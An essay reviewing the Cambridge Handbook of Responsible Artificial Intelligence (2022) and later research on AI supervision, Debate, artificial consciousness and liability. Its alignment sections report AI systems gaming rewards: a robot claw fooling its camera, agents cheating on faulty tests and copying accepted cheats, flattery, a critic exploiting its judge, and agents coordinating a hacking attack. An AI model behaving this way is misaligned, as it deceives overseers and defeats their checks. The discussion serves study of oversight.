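# The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence (2022)

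## The handbook, its Freiburg origins and its idea of responsible AI

*The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* collects 28 chapters on how societies should supervise and regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and on who should answer for the harm it does. Silja Voeneky, Philipp Kellmeyer, Oliver Mueller and Wolfram Burgard edited it, and Cambridge University Press published it online on 28 October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. "Responsible AI" is an umbrella term for AI whose development and use meet ethical and legal standards. The book's eight parts run to about 500 pages and cover foundations, approaches to governance, liability, fairness and non-discrimination, data governance, corporate governance, healthcare and neurotechnology, and security and armed conflict.

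Most of the authors are lawyers or philosophers. Much of the law they discuss is European, but one chapter covers China's rules for algorithms and another South Korea's contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. They do not defend a common thesis. Some take seriously the prospect of AI that exceeds human intelligence, while one attributes such talk to science fiction. Some think existing law can handle most of the problems, and others want new law. It would therefore usually be a mistake to attribute one chapter's position to the handbook as a whole.

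### From a research group to a book

The project began as a research focus for the academic year 2018/19 at the Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies (FRIAS), part of the University of Freiburg in Germany. Its four organisers later edited the handbook. Burgard is a roboticist, Kellmeyer a neurologist who also works on the ethics of neurotechnology, Mueller a philosopher of technology, and Voeneky a scholar of international law who once sat on the German Ethics Council. According to FRIAS, in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, they wanted to find out whether national laws, treaties and non-binding codes of conduct could adequately govern dealings between people and intelligent systems and settle who is liable. They also planned to study how these technologies affect philosophical ideas of agency, and to examine technical safeguards in algorithms and hardware. The legal and philosophical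 work became most of the book, which contains very little engineering.

The research focus became a "Saltus" group, which the university supported from 2018 to 2021 under a programme for interdisciplinary research. At least one member was interested in catastrophic risk from the start. The University of Freiburg's *Responsible AI* page lists talks that Voeneky gave on existential risks in 2016, one of them at a Cambridge research centre on the subject. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded that centre, later co-wrote the handbook's second chapter, on AI that acts only as a delegate of humans. This connection may help explain why a series of law handbooks includes such a chapter.

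In June 2020 the group and the Freiburg unit of ELLIS, a European network for machine-learning research, held a two-day conference, on Zoom because of the pandemic. In *Conference rooms remain closed but*, the Freiburg research cluster BrainLinks-BrainTools reported 40 programme items and more than 120 registrations from over 20 countries, and mentioned a conference volume as one goal. The programme was already quite similar to the later book, with sessions on liability, company law, autonomous weapons and brain data, and an interview with Tallinn on the "ultimate risks" of advanced AI.

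The University of Freiburg's announcement, *Publication of the Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes all 28 chapters as the work of conference participants. The programme, *Conference Global Perspectives on Responsible AI 2020* (2020), confirms this for 22 chapters, counting four that an organiser wrote or co-wrote. The other six are by people the programme does not list, though some may have been in the audience. This matters a little for dating the arguments, many of which took shape in mid-2020 before several contributors reworked them to respond to the European Commission's 2021 draft AI Act.

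The editors thank FRIAS for funding in the *Acknowledgements*, and a footnote there gives a German Research Foundation project number. The Baden-Württemberg Stiftung, a foundation of Freiburg's home state, supported a related project, AI Trust. No technology company is listed, though a co-founder of the software company SAP endowed the Klaus Tschira Foundation, which supported Kellmeyer's work.

Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues' *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is free to download in full. Cambridge University Press holds the copyright, and the online version has a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-ND 4.0. People may copy and share the text in any medium if they credit the source (BY) and do so for non-commercial purposes (NC), but they need permission to distribute derivative works (ND), such as a translation or an abridgement. A lecturer can therefore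 post a chapter on a course page, but a charity that wants to circulate it in Spanish must ask first, as must a publisher that wants to sell it in an anthology. Pictures and other third-party material may need separate permission. Cambridge also sold a hardback, which cost £150 when Matija Franklin reviewed the handbook in *Prometheus* (2023), a journal of innovation studies.

### What the word "responsible" describes

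The editors never define "responsible AI" exactly. In the *Introduction*, Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues (2022) present the book as a basis for spelling out what the features of responsible AI could be. They come closest to a standard when they say that its governance should further scientific and technological progress, and the stability and flourishing of individuals and humanity. Few would reject this standard, but it gives no guidance when progress and stability conflict. The research group's own description, reported on BrainLinks-BrainTools' *Responsible AI* page, is somewhat firmer because it ties AI to human rights, which are backed by treaties and courts, as well as to ethics and flourishing.

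Part of the difficulty is that the phrase "responsible AI" is ambiguous. People normally call a person or an institution responsible. Applied to AI, the word can mean that the machine itself behaves responsibly, or that the people who build, sell and use it do. The meaning varies between the handbook's chapters.

The opening chapter, Burgard's *Artificial Intelligence*, supplies the technical background. He contrasts systems that imitate human behaviour with systems that act rationally, which usually means maximising an objective function, a numerical score for how good a state of affairs is. For a cleaning robot, the score might be the cleanliness of the work surface minus a penalty for the robot's actions. Such a robot can do better than one that copies people, because people do not clean optimally. But humans often cannot read the structures a system has learned, which makes it hard to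 verify. An analytical proof is often impossible for safety-critical software, so engineers rely on statistical evidence, such as results from long field tests of self-driving cars. If Burgard is right, manufacturers would often be unable to comply with a law that required proof of safety.

Burgard closes with problems that he leaves to the other chapters. People need explanations from systems that can hurt them. Training takes a lot of data, some of it private. When a fleet of robots learns jointly from its users, someone has to make sure that no user teaches it dangerous behaviour. He also forecasts that by 2030 AI will enter work that requires advanced training, and cites a neural network that matched dermatologists at detecting skin cancer from photographs. The forecast has held up well, although he did not foresee how it would come true. His survey covers robots, image recognition and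 the board game Go, but not language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn applies the word "responsible" to the machine itself. She writes about artificial moral agents, which Voeneky and colleagues summarise as AI systems able to recognise morally relevant factors and take them into account in what they do. She borrows a ranking of four types from the philosopher James Moor. The first and lowest type merely has good or bad effects, such as a watch that helps its owner get to an appointment on time. The second has a value built in by its designers, such as a cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The third type, explicit moral agents, process moral considerations as such and use them to reach decisions, much as a chess program processes positions. The fourth, full moral agents, also have consciousness and free will, and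 so far only humans qualify. Misselhorn thinks engineers can sensibly aim for the third type.

Misselhorn illustrates this with a care robot for old people. A robot built only for safety would avoid every risk to the patient's health. It would refuse the patient a second glass of wine, repeat reminders to take tablets until the patient complied, and call the family as soon as the patient was silent for long. An ethical robot would also give weight to the patient's autonomy and privacy, and so would sometimes accept a risk the patient has chosen to run. Misselhorn suggests that the robot could learn how its user ranks these values and act on that ranking. For her, safety is one moral value among several, and engineers who treat it as the whole of machine ethics will build overbearing machines.

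None of this makes the robot morally responsible for what it does, because on Misselhorn's view responsibility requires free will and intentions of one's own, and a machine on the third rung has neither. This can lead to what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine does something terrible that nobody intended, could have foreseen or was in a position to stop. A human supervisor does not reliably close the gap, since supervisors may be unable to stay alert for hours and may know only what the system reports. Misselhorn thinks it is unfair to put all the blame on someone for having pressed a button. Whether such gaps exist is still disputed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a later Cambridge handbook, argues that the use of autonomous AI does not cause one.

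Christoph Durt, another philosopher, would object to Misselhorn's question because it starts from a comparison with humans. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Integration into the Human Lifeworld*, Durt (2022) denies that AI is either merely a tool or an artificial subject. He argues that people who call it a tool overlook that it has to deal with things that have meaning for people. A self-driving car, unlike a nuclear power station, has to respond to stop signs and to a pedestrian who looks about to cross. These belong to what Durt, following the philosopher Edmund Husserl, calls the lifeworld, which is the world as people experience and understand it, including its customs and rules. Durt also rejects the idea that AI is a subject with beliefs and a will, because computation works only on the form of symbols, not on their meaning.

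Durt argues for this through the Turing Test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Durt points out that "intelligent" can describe either a solution or the way someone reached it. A pupil who copies from the teacher's manual hands in intelligent solutions without understanding them. Turing's judge sees only the solutions, and by interpreting the messages contributes the meaning that people afterwards attribute to the machine. Durt recommends studying AI together with the humans, the data and the lifeworld around it, instead of looking for understanding inside the computer. He does not say who has what obligations to whom in that larger arrangement, which a regulator would need to know.

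Some of Durt's remarks about what machines can do now look wrong. He wrote that predicting probable words is not sufficient for a genuine conversation, and that reports of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, coming close to passing the Turing Test were much exaggerated. Chatbots that grew out of word prediction now routinely hold long, responsive conversations with people. This doesn't undermine his argument about meaning, since he allowed that a machine might one day pass as human. His case against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks as flexibly as humans do, is weaker. He objects that its believers have no computational account of what intelligence is, but people often get things to work before they can explain them. Aspirin, an example from Jonathan Zittrain's chapter in the same book, came into use about a century before scientists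 could say how it works.

The lawyers mostly ask which humans have duties rather than what the machine is. Jan Lieder, writing on company law, advises lawmakers not to recognise "e-persons" as directors. He wants human boards to disclose how they use AI and to report on their strategy and ethical guidelines for it. Others would require companies to pay into a fund before they sell a risky product, or hold states to the rule that humans must be able to understand and assess any AI used in war.

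Assigning duties to humans gets harder where the law depends on what someone knew or intended. Stefan Thomas discusses the example of cartels, where competition law distinguishes illegal coordination between rivals from innocent parallel behaviour partly by looking at human conduct and states of mind. Independent pricing programs could push prices up together without any human having agreed to anything, leaving the usual test without the evidence it relies on. Thomas asks whether lawyers can interpret the existing ban on cartels to cover this case.

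### Six senses of responsibility

The handbook's reception is hard to measure. On 24 April 2026 the publisher's page for *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) showed "Cited by 12", without explaining what the number counts. Each chapter has its own identifier, so the figure probably includes citations of the whole book but not of single chapters. The only review Cambridge quotes there, by Franklin, is favourable. It is interesting mainly because Franklin does some sorting that the editors did not, using the philosopher Nicole Vincent's 2011 taxonomy of six meanings of responsibility.

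| Sense | What it means to be responsible | Subjects of the chapters that Franklin places here |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue | To have a good character and a record of doing the right thing | Autonomous weapons |
| Role | To have obligations that come with a position | AI delegates; artificial moral agents; whose agent an AI is |
| Outcome | To deserve blame for an action or its result | Democracy; discriminatory AI; national security |
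| Causal | To have brought something about | Company boards; finance; armed conflict |
| Capacity | To have the mental abilities that moral agency requires | AI technology; statistical profiling; brain–computer interfaces |
| Liability | To have to put things right afterwards | Payments into a fund; a global AI charter; liability law |

Suppose a care robot gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug. The robot caused the harm but lacks the capacity to be a moral agent, and the hospital was supposed to supervise it. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the manufacturer still has to pay compensation. One person can then say that no one is responsible and another that the manufacturer is, and both can be right because the first means blame and the second means liability. Some arguments over responsibility gaps are of this kind. Legislators can make a company liable without fault, so victims can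 be compensated even when nobody is to blame.

Franklin makes a fair point that the contributors do not draw Vincent's distinctions themselves. He also concludes that liability gets more attention in the book than any other sense of responsibility. That is plausible for a law handbook, but his own sorting does not establish it, since he files three chapters under liability and three under each of four other senses. One of the three liability chapters, Thomas Metzinger's proposal for a global charter, fits poorly because worldwide safety standards and the prevention of an arms race are obligations that come before any damage, which is closer to Vincent's sense of role.

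Franklin also places only 16 of the 28 chapters. The 12 left out include the whole part on data governance, which would be hard to fit in. Its chapters are mainly about what rights people have over information about themselves and when the state may override those rights. In these chapters "responsible AI" means little more than AI that respects the law, and the disagreements are about what the law should be.

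## Advanced AI: supervision, arms races and artificial suffering

Jaan Tallinn and Richard Ngo ask how people could hand work to AGI, which did not exist when they wrote, and still keep control of it. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger share their worry about machines that nobody fully understands. Zittrain wants a record of where society relies on such machines, and Metzinger wants governments to ban one line of research until 2050.

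### Delegates with no goals of their own

Most software is a tool that does particular tasks through an interface designed in advance. Tallinn and Ngo give two reasons why AGI will not fit this model. Its range of tasks will be too wide for a fixed interface, so people will instruct it in ordinary language. And a job such as running a company involves many decisions that nobody can specify beforehand. The other extreme is full autonomy, in which an AI acquires goals during training and pursues them for as long as it runs, whether or not people keep a veto. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks current methods will lead to full autonomy if researchers keep using them.

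Supervised delegation lies between the two. The AI would make decisions and carry them out on request, but it would have no lasting goals outside the jobs people give it. Tallinn and Ngo call a delegate aligned with a person if it tries to do only what that person intends, within the scope of the delegated tasks. The word "tries", which they take from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, separates motives from competence, so a delegate that misreads a vague request is mistaken but still aligned. The word "only" means that an aligned delegate doesn't do helpful things that nobody asked for, or stop its user from making a series of bad choices.

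They add a principle of deference, under which designers should be wary of AIs that act when their principals have explicitly told them not to. The principle applies only to orders not to act, so a delegate may still refuse to do something illegal or unethical. They argue that a more ambitious alignment with a person's ideal preferences or true interests would allow the AI to conclude that it knows better than the person. It might then hide information or disobey.

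An AI is also always aligned with a particular principal, the person or group it acts for. A developer wants the AI to obey users within the terms of service, and a government wants it to obey them within the law. Misselhorn's care robot should pour the second glass of wine if the patient is its principal, but perhaps not if the hospital is. Tallinn and Ngo say that the choice of principal is a matter for politics. That is reasonable, but a perfectly aligned delegate could then serve a bad principal very well.

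### How training goes wrong

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards. Outer alignment is the problem of rewarding the right thing. In one experiment, a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the same reward.

Inner alignment is the problem of getting the system to learn the intended goal even when the reward is correct. Suppose developers train an AI to follow instructions in a virtual world full of traps. A trapped AI usually cannot finish its task, so avoiding traps leads to more reward. The AI might avoid them in order to finish the task, or it might come to value survival for its own sake. Both versions earn nearly the same reward, so training is not guaranteed to produce the first. Tallinn and Ngo compare this with evolution,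 which left humans caring directly about food and sex rather than genetic fitness. Developers can easily fix the trap example by sometimes telling the AI to walk into a trap and rewarding it for obeying, but a general system will pick up many such incentives that nobody foresaw.

They first propose collecting more data from users. Training and deployment would become a continuous cycle, in which users report when an AI misunderstood them, contradicted itself or acted without instructions. Developers would penalise even useful behaviour if it went beyond the task. It is much easier to judge whether an AI stayed within its task than the long-term effects of its actions.

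Tallinn and Ngo do not expect this to be enough. Experts already struggle to tell whether a Go program's move is a mistake or a brilliant play. An AI that learns from human approval can also raise its reward by influencing the humans. Milder forms of this already occur. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) mentions flattery, bragging and misleading the user as behaviours that flawed reward signals tend to reinforce.

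Tallinn and Ngo propose using AI to help supervise AI. A reward model learns to imitate human evaluations and can then score billions of training steps that no person has time to watch. It needs a steady supply of new human evaluations, because in experiments without new evaluations, agents eventually found undesirable behaviour that still scored highly. Interpretability tools are meant to explain how a network makes decisions, so that developers could penalise bad motives even when the behaviour is good. When Tallinn and Ngo wrote, these tools were far from able to detect deception in sophisticated models.

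In recursive supervision, people delegate supervision to an AI, which another AI may supervise in turn. The main example is Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, each has an incentive to expose the other's errors, and in theory training should favour arguments that are hard to rebut. Tallinn and Ngo identify two bottlenecks, which are whether the debaters can find the flaws in a deceptive argument and whether the judge can recognise which accusations are right.

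### What tests of Debate have found

Debates between AIs help human judges, but not by much. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of the same AI model then argued, one for a true statement and one for a false one. After reading the debate, participants picked the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. A single AI arguing for one answer produced no gain. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so one person reading one debate is still a weak supervisor. Group votes that gave confident members more weight were right 65.3% of the time.

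The results for weaker AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance. In an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges given the profiles and beliefs of particular people judged claims about COVID-19 correctly 78.5% of the time with the help of a debate, against 70.1% for human judges. The two findings are compatible, since an AI judge can be more accurate than people and still learn little from the debate.

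Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest why AI judges differ. They paired strong models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems, and debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings is a small sample, but a developer could measure both conditions before relying on debate, and they correspond fairly closely to Tallinn and Ngo's two bottlenecks.

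The original proposal was to train the debaters, which none of these experiments did. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did so, training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge and using the correct answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the judge's approval rose while the share of correct answers fell, the same failure as in the robot claw example. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and peak accuracy was slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%.

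In early runs, the critic came to win almost every debate by exploiting a weakness in the judge, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. That is awkward for the theory, because competition between the debaters was supposed to favour the truth without much help from a referee. Researchers can also check answers in mathematics, but debate would matter most for questions whose answers they can't check, where a developer might not notice that the judge had become unreliable.

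### When agents supervise one another

Tallinn and Ngo expect some recursive supervision to arise naturally once many AIs are at work. For instance, a self-driving car might report another for driving erratically, and that report could become a training signal. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that watching other agents can also make behaviour worse. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 AI agents programming problems that each contained a faulty test, which agents could pass only by breaking the rules. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In a later one, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

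Vaid then added an AI reviewer. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. The reviewer and the agents were the same model, which recognised almost every violation as a reviewer but still committed violations as a worker, so better detection would not have solved the problem. Warnings from honest agents worked better. When the record did not label the cheat, warnings cut the number of cheats from 54 in 84 cases to 18. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

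The study is limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem, and about 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, so whether cheating spreads depends on the model. Delegates that are already well aligned might supervise one another usefully, but relying on mutual supervision to make up for poor alignment looks risky.

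### Competition and OpenAI's promises

Tallinn and Ngo raise a serious objection to their own proposal. An AI that never waits for a human decision is faster than one that does, as high-frequency trading already shows, so the developers who supervise least may win a race. They reply that expecting a race helps to cause one, so describing a different goal may weaken the race. They also think alignment is easier to cooperate on than capabilities, because a powerful misaligned AI could harm everyone, including its developer's rivals.

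Carmakers could cooperate by sharing data about crashes and about moments when a human had to take the wheel, without revealing the rest of what their cars record. Tallinn and Ngo also describe a divide between researchers who worry about near-term risks and those who worry about long-term ones. The first group mostly works on supervising existing systems, and the second on automating the supervision of future ones. Tallinn and Ngo want the two groups to collaborate, since anyone who hopes to automate supervision should know how it works in practice. Developers might even slow down capabilities research, though that would take a lot of trust or strong enforcement.

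The chapter cites OpenAI's capped-profit structure, which limited what investors could earn, as evidence that companies can bind themselves. The cap no longer exists, and according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders have held ordinary stock since a reorganisation in October 2025, so their stock gains value in proportion to the company's success. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's board and owns 26%. It will receive significantly more stock if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, so a charity would still get a large part of an enormous windfall.

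Tallinn and Ngo also cite a clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter (reproduced in the policy archive AGORA) that commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Euronews (2026) reported that *Our principles* (2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does not mention stepping aside. The omission doesn't cancel the promise, but it gives little reason to think that OpenAI expects to keep it. OpenAI says its new structure helps it raise capital and attract staff, and competition for these is the pressure that Tallinn and Ngo hoped such commitments would withstand.

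### Answers without explanations

Better interpretability would also help with what Zittrain calls intellectual debt, which society takes on when it uses an answer without knowing why it works. People used aspirin for about a century before they knew why it worked, and that debt was well worth taking on. Zittrain worries that machine learning extends this practice from drugs to almost everything.

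He gives three reasons to worry. First, an unexplained system may fail in strange ways. Students altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image recognition classified it as guacamole. Second, systems can interact and produce results nobody planned. In 2011 a biologist found a used book about flies on Amazon for $1.7 million. One seller's program set its price at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival's program set its own at 127.059% of the first. Each rule makes some commercial sense, but together they multiplied the prices by about 1.27 every round. Third, much of the data belongs to companies, which may be satisfied with answers that work, even without a theory.

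Zittrain's remedy is a kind of balance sheet on which society would record where it relies on unexplained answers. Researchers would look for explanations first where the stakes are high, as in health predictions, and could leave pizza recipes unexplained. Once a hidden dataset or algorithm reached a certain level of public use, academics would get a copy, or a third party would hold one in escrow. He does not say what that level should be or who would enforce it.

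The comparison with medicine is less alarming than Zittrain makes it sound. Regulators approve drugs with unknown mechanisms because trials show that they work, and careful testing can sometimes substitute for theory in AI too. Testing works less well when the system meets conditions that the tests didn't cover. Recursive supervision could increase the intellectual debt, because people would be relying on one unexplained system to check another.

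### Metzinger's charter and the ban until 2050

In *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, Metzinger makes 15 recommendations to the European Union in five problem areas. The first is a race to the bottom, in which research moves to countries with low safety standards, much as companies move their profits to avoid tax. The others are an AI arms race, artificial consciousness, threats to social cohesion such as mass unemployment and manipulation, and research ethics. He adds that governments react too slowly to new technology and need new institutions to catch up.

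He is frank about the prospects. He thinks most of his goals are unlikely to be realised in time, and he singles out seven recommendations:

- a global charter
- a ban on research into offensive autonomous weapons
- a diplomatic initiative against an arms race
- the ban on research that risks artificial consciousness
- a fair distribution of the gains from AI
- research on retraining workers
- training for a new generation of AI ethicists

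The last two are surprising, since they need money but no treaty. He doesn't explain why he is so pessimistic about them.

His argument for banning research on artificial consciousness runs as follows:

1. Research could create conscious experience in machines, deliberately or by accident. He calls this possibility synthetic phenomenology.
2. Conscious machines might have experiences that they would avoid if they had the choice, including suffering.
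3. Such systems could be copied quickly, so the suffering could multiply on a vast scale.
4. There is no good theory of consciousness, nor any good theory of suffering that applies to all kinds of hardware, so nobody can calculate the risk.
5. It is unethical to run incalculable risks of this magnitude.

He concludes that there should be a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at synthetic phenomenology or knowingly risks it.

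The fifth premise is the weakest. If nobody can calculate the risk, its "magnitude" can only mean how bad the worst outcome would be, and almost any new technology has a terrible imaginable outcome. The ban also has incalculable downsides. For example, conscious machines might have mostly good lives, a possibility Metzinger gives no weight. He ends by quoting a principle that expensive precautions can be worthwhile against unlikely risks if enough is at stake, but applying it requires at least a rough idea of how unlikely the risk is.

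A more modest argument for a ban is more convincing. People can lift a ban later but cannot undo suffering that has already happened, so waiting is sensible if it holds back little research. That depends on the ban's scope. A ban on deliberate attempts to build conscious machines would hold back little, but Metzinger's formal recommendation is much wider, because it omits the word "knowingly" and covers all research that "risks" synthetic phenomenology.

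Metzinger also wants the EU to fund research on consciousness, including computational models of experience and suffering. Most of this is consistent with the ban, since scientists can study brains and compare theories without building anything that might feel. The computational models are harder to reconcile with it because, on some theories, a sufficiently detailed model of a conscious process would itself be conscious. Researchers would need a theory of consciousness that they don't yet have to know whether their model was. It would make more sense to tie the end of the ban to progress on that theory than to a date.

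### The dispute over model welfare

In September 2026, Microsoft's AI chief attacked the AI company Anthropic for taking the possibility of conscious AI seriously (Suleyman, 2026, *A warning about 'model welfare'*). Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document called the "constitution", in which it says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally). Anthropic also interviewed a model it was retiring and gave the model a blog.

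Suleyman makes three objections. First, Anthropic's reasoning is circular, because the company trains Claude to express uncertainty about its moral status, and people then take those expressions as a sign that Claude may have moral status. Second, Anthropic encourages Claude to imitate human traits, so Claude will naturally seem to have a self. Third, consciousness is probably biological. It likely evolved to keep organisms alive, and language models have no bodies to keep stable. He also fears that people could not control a very capable AI that believed it had rights.

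Suleyman is right that what Claude says about itself is poor evidence, but the same would be true of a model trained by its developer to deny being conscious. The biological argument is a better reason for doubt, though he grants that the science is not settled, which is hard to reconcile with his flat statement that AIs are not conscious. On control, he cites an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents coordinated a hacking attack, by his own account to score well on a benchmark. The case shows that agents can be dangerous without believing they have rights, but not whether such a belief would make them more dangerous.

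Suleyman wants AI to have no motivations of its own and to pursue goals that humans set, which is close to Tallinn and Ngo's aligned delegate. He and Metzinger would prefer a world without conscious machines, but they disagree about how much anyone knows. Metzinger wrote in *Fifteen Recommendations* (2018), an earlier version of the charter, that self-conscious machines would have to be treated as having rights. Suleyman thinks that even raising the possibility with a model is dangerous.

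The dispute also exposes a problem with the narrower version of Metzinger's ban. A company that admits it may be creating a moral patient would struggle to deny that it knowingly risks synthetic phenomenology, while one whose leaders are certain that AI cannot feel could easily deny it, even if it were building much the same system. The ban would therefore give developers a reason not to investigate whether their systems can feel.

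## Who chooses a risk and who pays for the damage

Tallinn and Ngo leave the question of whom an AI should act for to politics. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) shows that the answer matters even when everyone wants the same result, because an individual and a designer can reasonably have different attitudes to risk.

### One rescue or a hundred

Suppose a computer must send its only rescue team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral system, which compares only averages, will always take it. Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue even after careful thought, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. Her intuition is even stronger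 if the chance of saving three falls to 34%, where the gamble is still slightly better on average.

Suppose a designer has to pick one rule for many cases in which an AI can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Over 100 independent cases, the cautious rule saves exactly 100 people and the gamble saves 150 on average. The gamble does worse only if it succeeds 33 times or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.04%, so caution looks unreasonable over that many cases. But the AI might act for its user, who faces a single choice, or for the designers and regulators, who settle thousands of them at once, and users would want a different program from designers and regulators. Thoma calls the question of whom the AI represents the "moral proxy problem".

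Engineers usually build systems to maximise the average value of their objective function. According to Thoma, this sides with the designer, mostly without the engineers noticing. In favour of the user, she argues that it is unfair to blame the owner of a self-driving car for a gamble that makes sense only across a whole fleet. Reasonable people also differ about risk, so perhaps each owner should be able to choose a risk setting. In favour of the designer, she notes that designers do face the choice for the whole fleet, and that it is partly luck whose car ends up in an emergency. Thoma doesn't decide between the two, but she argues that the AI cannot act for both, since a program cannot be cautious and risk-neutral in the same case. This also makes it harder to say that users and designers share responsibility, because one of them will have to answer for a choice that looks wrong from their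 perspective.

The designer's argument works only over many cases. If the chance of saving three people is 34%, 100 gambles will save fewer than 100 people nearly half the time. The cases must also be independent, as Thoma assumes. Cars that run the same software may all have the same error in their probability estimates, and thousands of choices could then go wrong together.

A better argument for the gamble starts from the people in danger. Suppose four people know that one of them will be in the first accident and three in the second, but don't know who will be in which. Each has a 25% chance of survival under the cautious rule and 37.5% under the gamble. All four should prefer the gamble, however cautious they are, even if there is only one case.

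### A deposit against future damage

When many copies of a product fail together, the damage can exceed everything its maker owns. The mathematician Thorsten Schmidt and Silja Voeneky, one of the handbook's editors, therefore propose that companies put money aside in advance. Their proposal appears in the handbook's second part, *Current and Future Approaches to AI Governance*.

They think that permits and lawsuits, the usual tools, both have serious gaps. Companies can get round permit procedures, and their examples are the Boeing 737 MAX and the diesel emissions scandal. Lawsuits come after the damage, and a company can limit what it pays by settling or by declaring bankruptcy. The draft AI Act of 2021 required no permit for high-risk AI, and it had no relevant rules on liability. Schmidt and Voeneky's scheme would supplement permits and lawsuits, and would work like this:

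1. The law lists the types of AI product that look high-risk. A commission of independent experts examines each such product, using past data or, for a new product, test cases.
2. The experts write risk scenarios, each with a possible loss and a probability.
3. They set the regulatory capital, taking the company's finances into account.
4. The company pays this money into a fund before it sells the product. The fund pays for any damage the product causes.
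5. The company monitors the product in use and collects data on its effects.
6. It also develops a safety test, with a benchmark that the commission sets. It cannot sell the product without one.
7. The commission reviews the risk regularly, perhaps every year, and can change the amount of capital.
8. If the product has caused no damage after perhaps 5–10 years, the company gets its money back.

The scheme lets countries make different choices. A country with an ageing population and poor public transport might allow self-driving cars on the road early, provided the fund could pay for accidents.

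### Why a company ignores the worst case

Schmidt and Voeneky use a simple model in which a company chooses between two products, and the failure of either would bankrupt it. Because the company cannot lose more than it has, it counts bankruptcy as zero, however much damage it leaves unpaid, so it prefers whichever product earns more if it succeeds. In the German version of the chapter (Schmidt and Vöneky 2021, *Neue Wege zur adaptiven Regulierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Technologien*), they add that ignoring extreme risks can therefore be quite rational for a company.

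Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Company's wealth after success (95% chance) | 110 | 120 |
| Unpaid damage after failure (5% chance) | 100 | 1,900 |
| Average result for the company | 104.5 | 114 |
| Average unpaid damage | 5 | 95 |
| Average result for society | 99.5 | 19 |

The company chooses B, although society would do far better with A. Schmidt and Voeneky write that neither the size nor the probability of the worst case affects the choice. They are right about size, but probability is irrelevant only because their two products are equally likely to fail. If B succeeded only 85% of the time, the company would expect 102 from it and would choose A.

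To correct the incentive, they borrow a formula from research on systemic risk in banking:

ρ = (g / c) × P × ES

Here ρ is the regulatory capital and P is the probability of bankruptcy. ES, the expected shortfall, is the average unpaid damage in only the cases where the company goes bankrupt, because averaging over all cases would count the probability twice. The cost to society of each unit of unpaid damage is g, and c is the value the company puts on a unit of money today. If g and c are both 1, the capital is 5 for A and 95 for B. After subtracting these amounts, the company expects the same as society, 99.5 from A and 19 from B, and chooses A.

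Experts will disagree about the probabilities, so Schmidt and Voeneky would average their estimates, giving more weight to experts whose past estimates varied less. If one expert's variance is a third of another's, the first gets a weight of 75%. If the first recommends capital of 100 and the second recommends 20, the company pays 80. This is sensible for car accidents, where experts soon build up a record, but there is no record for a disaster that has never happened. The method would also give more weight to an expert who is always too optimistic by the same amount, because that expert's variance would be low.

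### Testing the scheme

The formula gives the right amount for a charge that the company never gets back, but Schmidt and Voeneky propose a deposit. A company that sells B has a 95% chance of recovering its 95, so if the fund pays interest, the deposit costs it less than 5 on average. It would still choose B, by about 109 to 104. If the fund pays no interest, and the company could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, a five-year wait raises the average cost to about 24 and the company switches to A. The company's choice can therefore depend on whether the fund pays interest, which the chapter doesn't discuss.

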